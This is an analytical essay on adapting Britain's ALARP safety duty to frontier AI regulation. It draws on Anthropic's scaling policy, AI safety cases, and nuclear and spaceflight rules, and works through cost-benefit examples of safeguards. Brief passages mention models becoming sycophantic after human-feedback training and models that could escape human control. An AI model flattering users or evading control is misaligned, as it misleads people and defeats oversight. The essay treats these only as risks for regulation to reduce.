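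Karnofsky's other main complaint is about strict thresholds. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the same concern, that burdensome consequences gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. This part of his case supports something like a middle region, because a duty that also applied below the threshold could ease the pressure by making less depend on which side of the line a model was on.

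Karnofsky's preferred standard also partly resembles ALARP. He wants companies to achieve the most risk reduction they can "per unit of business pain", and objects to safeguards that impose huge burdens for a modest gain in safety. ALARP's gross disproportion test would excuse a company from many of those safeguards too. But his standard only helps a company decide which safeguard to adopt first, whereas the ALARP test also determines when it may stop adding them.

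The defence is also weaker now than in 2024. In September of that year, Karnofsky estimated that policymakers might be able to base regulations on tested practices in "two or so years", a period that ended in autumn 2026. He has never argued that voluntary policies would be enough to keep risk low. In 2026 he observed that, in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than something no developer has tried. If he is right, leaving the duty out of voluntary commitments has made it harder to put into law, because regulators have no developer's example to copy.

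## Could an ALARP duty work for frontier AI?

No developer appears to have adopted an ALARP duty, so a regulator would have to base one for frontier AI on British practice and the work of the few researchers who have considered the idea. The duty would probably work well for cheap safeguards. It would be much less reliable for expensive decisions, such as delaying a model or keeping its weights private, because these depend on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well. Britain is revising its nuclear version of the duty, and some of the proposed changes would suit AI badly.

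### The proposal at its best

Koessler and colleagues describe ALARP as a rule for risks that fall between two thresholds. They present this as an option that nuclear power, aerospace and shipping already use, but do not recommend it over other rules for this middle tier.

High safety costs are an argument for loosening a single risk limit, but every company then benefits from the looser limit, including those that could cheaply do better. ALARP avoids this problem by using two thresholds, with costs affecting only how far below the upper one each company must reduce its risk.

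A regulator could strengthen the proposal by following current British law more closely. Developers would have a statutory duty to reduce severe risks as far as reasonably practicable, however low those risks already were. A public body would set the ceiling. Developers would have to show that they had done enough, and a regulator with its own technical staff could reject their arguments. The regulator would publish guidance on good practice, so that most decisions needed no calculation. The company in the earlier examples would probably break the law if it left out identity checks that were worth more than they cost, even though its model was under the limit.

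Many of Koessler and colleagues' arguments for risk thresholds also apply to ALARP. Risk thresholds concern harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may track a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget consistently. And they leave the choice of safeguards to the company, so regulators do not lock in methods that soon become obsolete.

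ALARP lacks one of the advantages they list for thresholds fixed in advance, which is that a company cannot easily decide, once it sees the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Under ALARP, the company judges whether each safeguard is "reasonably practicable" after it knows the cost, so the proposal depends heavily on the ceiling and the regulator.

Koessler and colleagues also set out the case against risk thresholds. Risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate, a general-purpose technology has too many uses to foresee, companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, and people disagree about how much risk to accept. Mainly because the risks are so hard to estimate, they conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to run further tests, for example, or notify a regulator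 that could veto the release. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given its own risk estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability has substantial benefits. The exception for benefits would be easy to abuse. An ALARP calculation would also need to be one piece of evidence among several, which is how British regulators already treat it.

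### What a developer would have to show

Like a nuclear operator, a frontier developer would use a safety case to show what further steps could reduce a risk and why it has not taken them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. Most concentrate on release and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want a safety case that begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model.

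Timing matters a great deal for ALARP because some of the safest options, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, become very expensive once a company has trained a model. If a developer waited until a week before release to ask what more it could do, it would find almost every option disproportionate.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan give an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data contain relevant information, and the dataset is too large to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer records each step, and whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it.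 That person may also accept that training on human feedback makes the model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

An ALARP case would also need to record the safety measures the developer rejected, such as filtering the training data more thoroughly, offering the most capable version only to identified researchers, or waiting for a better classifier. For each measure, the developer would have to estimate how much it would have reduced the risk, state its cost, and show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

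The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* already contains some practical checks for such a case. If a measure is too expensive in full, an applicant for a launch licence should consider adopting part of it. Under the same rule, an AI company that could not afford to check every user's identity would have to consider checking those who ask about pathogens. The regulator should also watch for "deluxe" versions of a measure that inflate its cost.

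The main danger is that the developer writes the safety case only to satisfy the regulator. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and the British government has complained that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed compliance documents. An AI developer could easily fill hundreds of pages with options it never seriously considered. A regulator would have to judge the case partly by whether preparing it had ever changed a decision.

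### A worked example for a model

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $20 million. Suppose also that preventing one death is worth $10 million.

Without the safeguard, the expected number of deaths is

10,000 deaths × 1/10,000 = 1 a year.

Halving the risk prevents 0.5 expected deaths a year, a benefit of $5 million, so the safeguard's $20 million cost is four times one year's benefit. The developer must add the safeguard if the disproportion factor is ten, which requires spending up to $50 million, but may decline if the factor is two, which lowers the limit to $10 million. So far this resembles the nuclear example, where the answer also depended on the factor.

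However, the probability is much less certain here than in the nuclear case, and the result changes completely if the true figure is a hundred times higher or lower.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Yearly benefit of halving it | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of two? | Required at a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | 4 | No | Yes |
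| 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | 40 | No | No |
| 1 in 1 million | $50,000 | 400 | No | No |

The safeguard is clearly worth its cost if the chance is 1 in 100, and no disproportion factor in common use would require it if the chance is 1 in a million. The choice between a factor of two and a factor of ten matters only if the chance is between about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 5,000, and few people would claim to know the risk from a frontier model that precisely. Even if a legislature carefully defined gross disproportion, it could therefore still leave most decisions about expensive safeguards to whoever estimates the probability.

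The other assumptions matter less. If the developer pays once for a safeguard that works for four years, the total benefit before discounting is $20 million, which covers the cost. If the developer has to rebuild the safeguard every year for a new model, the ratio stays at four. Valuing a life at $2 million would raise the ratio to 20 and excuse the developer at either factor.

The example also leaves out the ceiling. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The model's risk is ten times that limit, and would still be five times the limit with the safeguard. A regulator that applied the nuclear figure to AI would make the developer cut the risk by 90% before considering cost.

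Once the model reached that ceiling, halving the remaining risk would be worth only $500,000 a year, and even a disproportion factor of ten would not require spending more than $5 million a year. Under a strict ceiling, ALARP would therefore mostly require the cheaper improvements. It would require far more under a looser ceiling, such as the 1 in 10,000 that the company in the earlier examples chose.

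### When nobody can estimate the risk

The worked example illustrates the most serious objection to ALARP, which is that risk estimates for frontier AI are poor. Koessler and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of past incidents and partly to the split in knowledge between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

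Much of the risk also comes from deliberate misuse, and ONR leaves such security threats out of its tolerability framework. A regulator that applied ALARP to AI-assisted attacks would therefore go beyond British nuclear practice.

Some decisions are easy despite the uncertainty. If the chance of the disaster in the example is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, a safeguard that halves it for less than $50,000 a year is worth adding at any estimate in that range. If the safeguard costs more than $5 billion a year, it is never required, even at a factor of ten. A regulator could also compare two safeguards against the same danger without knowing its probability, since halving the risk for $1 million is better than cutting it by a tenth for $5 million. But most of the safeguards that companies and their critics argue about probably cost between $50,000 and $5 billion a year.

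A regulator could also improve the estimates, either by combining a company's data with government intelligence or by making its own estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and asking separate assessors how much the model helps at each stage. This would make it harder for any assessor to steer the final figure towards the one the company wants.

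None of this would make ALARP calculations reliable enough to settle cases about expensive safety measures. However, the duty as a whole depends less on these calculations than those cases do, and applying a risk threshold requires the same estimates.

### Harms with no upper limit

ALARP sets no limit on what a developer must spend to prevent an infinitely bad harm, because any reduction in the harm's probability is infinitely valuable and no finite cost is disproportionate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* nevertheless suggests that ALARP helps with harms whose severity appears infinite, such as human extinction. The required spending can be very large even if extinction is given a finite value. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $80 million, and with a disproportion factor of ten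 the developer would have to spend up to $800 million on it. That figure leaves out future generations, whose value is one of the judgements that Koessler and colleagues expect people to disagree about. The test would then require almost any measure that might help slightly, even though nobody could check whether it did.

Nuclear regulation has a better answer. The ONR draft sets a separate and more absolute test for the worst accidents, which doesn't rely on weighing their cost. An operator should show that it has "practically eliminated" accidents that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material, meaning that they are either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely because of the design.

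An AI regulator could do the same by setting an intolerable threshold for the loss of human control and using ALARP for harms whose size it can describe. However, ONR expects evidence of extremely low accident frequencies and several independent layers of protection. The AI Security Institute has doubts about existing safety methods, so a developer might be unable to pass the nuclear test if a regulator applied it strictly today. The test would then in effect ban any model that could plausibly escape control.

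### Good practice in a young industry

British nuclear operators usually rely on established good practice and standards, according to *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, but frontier AI has little established practice and few standards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan list the lack of standards for deriving safety requirements among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. Standards would give developers the easiest way to comply with an ALARP duty and regulators the easiest way to check that they have.

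British spaceflight shows that a government can impose an ALARP duty even where good practice is thin. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, the regulator may license a launch operator or spaceport only if the applicant has taken all reasonable steps to make its safety risks ALARP. The regulator must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the government's guidance, following suitable standards is often enough. Where standards are thin or don't quite fit, the applicant must keep adding measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

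The guidance contains no formula for gross disproportion, and the regulator does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis. As in nuclear regulation, an applicant's ability to pay is not considered. For a new rocket, the cost of safety is often impossible to separate from the cost of construction. The applicant then starts from a design already known to be reasonably practicable and considers what more it could add. An AI regulator could similarly start from the safeguards that leading developers already use and ask any company that does less to justify it.

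Spaceflight is an easier case than AI in some respects. The regulator could borrow HSE's boundaries for individual risk and look at the limits in other launching countries, such as the United States and Australia, which both limit expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch. Frontier AI has no comparable set of national limits. A launch is also a single event at a known place and time, whereas people all over the world may use a model for months, and some will try to get around its safeguards. The guidance is good evidence that a country can create the duty before an industry has much practice to draw on, but not that the duty has made launches safer.

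Once good practice does exist, companies and regulators may start to treat it as mandatory. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of the British government's taskforce on nuclear regulation, found that this often happens in nuclear power (Fingleton, 2025). When the latest plant adopts a new feature, that feature tends to become an expectation for the next one, even if the risk has not increased. This raises costs and holds back new designs. AI developers release new models far more often than anyone builds a reactor, so the same process could move much faster. It would then spread useful safeguards quickly, but also useless ones that a large company had adopted for other reasons.

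Fingleton wants operators, rather than regulators, to identify the relevant practices and to look for them in other hazardous industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals. This would help an AI regulator that had no established code to enforce. It would also give a developer some freedom to choose a convenient comparison, so the regulator would need enough expertise to challenge the choice.

### Benefits and victims outside the company

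A British nuclear operator is not allowed to count benefits outside its own undertaking when it argues against a safety measure. For frontier AI, most of the benefits and most of the possible victims are outside the company. A filter on questions about pathogens may cost the developer some revenue and may also slow down a vaccine researcher. A calculation on the British model would count the researcher's loss only as revenue the developer lost.

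Koessler and colleagues call how to weigh harms against benefits the key question in deciding how much risk to accept. They describe how shipping regulators answered it by calculating society's benefit from aviation, measured by company revenue, for each life lost, then applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

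The British practice of leaving a technology's benefits out of the ALARP test works less well when a safeguard changes those benefits, as the filter does. A regulator could let a developer count specific, documented losses to its users against a safeguard. Accepting general claims about curing diseases or economic growth would be riskier, since a developer could use them to argue against almost any safeguard.

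Developers may also object that they cannot foresee every harmful use of a general-purpose technology, any more than an electricity company can. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern, but point out that courts have long had to decide which consequences a person is responsible for, since merely causing a harm is not enough. A regulator would similarly have to specify which harms count. The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company built the product that caused it.

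The regulator would also have to decide whose safety counts. The spaceflight regulator considers effects across borders "with a view to maintaining good relationships with near neighbours". An AI model can contribute to harm in any country, and Koessler and colleagues suggest the limits may need to apply worldwide. They also note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an assessment covering only the next 12 months could miss that risk.

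Safeguards can create new dangers. Under the spaceflight guidance, if a measure moves a hazard from one group to another, the applicant subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, the applicant must separately reduce the risk from it to ALARP. The second rule would apply to the sycophancy in the earlier example, so the developer would have to reduce that risk as far as reasonably practicable, even if the measure that caused it made answers about weapons safer.

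### Competitors who do not comply

A national law cannot bind every developer. If one country required costly safeguards, its companies could lose customers to rivals abroad, and attackers could switch to models with weaker protections.

If half of the attackers that the new safeguard would stop in the worked example used another company's model instead, the yearly benefit would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million and the ratio would rise to eight. The safeguard would still be compulsory at a factor of ten. If 90% of them switched, the ratio would be 40 and the developer could refuse to adopt it. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the regulator lets a company count switching.

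Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies are allowed to take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The British rule against counting risks outside one's own undertaking prevents this, but it could force a company to pay for a safeguard that protects almost nobody. A reasonable compromise might let a company take into account models whose weights anyone can already download, because no one can withdraw them, but not models that a rival may release later.

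The cost side is just as difficult. ONR lets a nuclear operator count the profit it loses while a plant is shut down. Suppose an AI company would lose $1 billion in profit by delaying a model for six weeks. At a factor of ten, the duty would require the delay only if it prevented at least ten expected deaths, for example by removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. An ALARP duty that counted lost profit in full would therefore be weakest against the most commercially successful developers, but excluding lost profit would depart from nuclear practice.

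A common duty solves part of the problem. The spaceflight regulator applies the same standard to every applicant, whatever its size or finances, so no licensed company gains by doing less. An AI law could cover every model on sale in a country, including foreign ones. It would do little about models that people download or use from abroad, which would require international agreement. A ceiling would require that agreement too, because a company that stops at an intolerable threshold loses business to one that does not. That company also gives up much more than one that adds a single safeguard.

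### Vagueness and the nuclear experience

Koessler and colleagues report that critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation. Fingleton's review gives examples of each from nuclear power.

In one case, the company behind a Japanese-American reactor design proposed putting the spent fuel pool in the standard position for that type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected. They cited Sizewell B's limit on how high fuel may be lifted as good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense. In another case, designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

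These examples show a problem with how people applied ALARP more than with the test itself. Fingleton describes the alternatives to the fuel pool design as grossly disproportionate, so the company already didn't have to adopt them under the existing test. The problem was that operators often find it easier to add a measure than to argue with the regulator. When Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

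AI developers would probably be less compliant than nuclear operators. Fingleton attributes part of the nuclear industry's excessive caution to its being close to a monopoly, with little incentive to cut costs. Frontier AI companies compete intensely and lose money when they wait. An AI regulator should therefore worry more about companies using ambiguities to do less than about companies doing too much.

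Vagueness would help those companies, though ALARP is still clearer than the Seoul companies' "adequately" or OpenAI's "sufficiently", because it specifies what the company must compare and who has to justify the result. But a developer facing a large fine would have a fair complaint if it could not tell in advance whether a factor of two or ten applied.

### What Britain is changing

Fingleton's review recommended secondary legislation that would require a measure to be proportionate, instead of requiring an operator to show gross disproportion. The factors would include the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it might harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* connects the proposal to *Quantum v Baker*,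 the 2011 case in which a judge criticised the word "gross". Fingleton found lawyers divided over whether that remark is binding.

The review also wanted the government, rather than ONR, to define which risks are tolerable, because this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Regulators had made that judgement only because ministers had not. The government would then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

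Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but their detailed plans were more cautious. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) proposed to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, apparently keeping the phrase that Fingleton wanted to replace. An independent panel would clarify the terms of the tolerability framework for the nuclear industry, but would not revise the framework or the legal dose limits. The government also promised to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security when carrying out its functions, which ONR had said it lacked the authority to do.

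The panel was due to report by June 2026, and a consultation on the legal definition by the summer. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only ten of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable.

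ONR has changed less. Its consultation on new regulatory principles ran from 27 July to 18 September, with a final version expected in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft renames the lower boundary so that operators stop treating it as a target, but it leaves the case law on ALARP to other guidance, so it does not settle what gross disproportion means. ONR has also published a policy on how its inspectors should use good practice.

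The government describes its programme as smarter regulation, not deregulation. Stirling and Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), arguing that the reforms rest on assumptions instead of evidence and play down the safety risks.

The most useful lesson for AI is to define the test in law at the outset. A legislature could state which costs count, including whether lost profit does, and roughly how the disproportion factor should rise with the severity of the harm. Nuclear operators and their regulator have managed without a legal definition because they share decades of practice, which AI companies and a new regulator would not have.

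Fingleton's argument about who should define tolerability also applies to AI, because what counts as tolerable depends on values as well as evidence. The figures used in other industries vary too widely for a regulator to settle the question scientifically. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, whereas Fingleton would give the decision to ministers. Either would be more legitimate than AI companies, which currently choose their own thresholds. Ministers are accountable to voters, but they may also want the investment that AI companies bring.

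Presuming that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP would be a mistake for AI. The presumption makes sense for a nuclear plant whose risk the regulator can check with some confidence. An AI company could qualify for it by producing a low risk estimate, and would then have no further duty to add even a cheap safeguard.

Letting the regulator weigh growth and national security would be even riskier. Nearly every frontier developer could claim that a delay would harm the economy or help a foreign rival, and the regulator would have no reliable way to compare that claim with a small change in the chance of a disaster. Under the spaceflight rules, by contrast, public safety takes priority over the operator's interests and national security.
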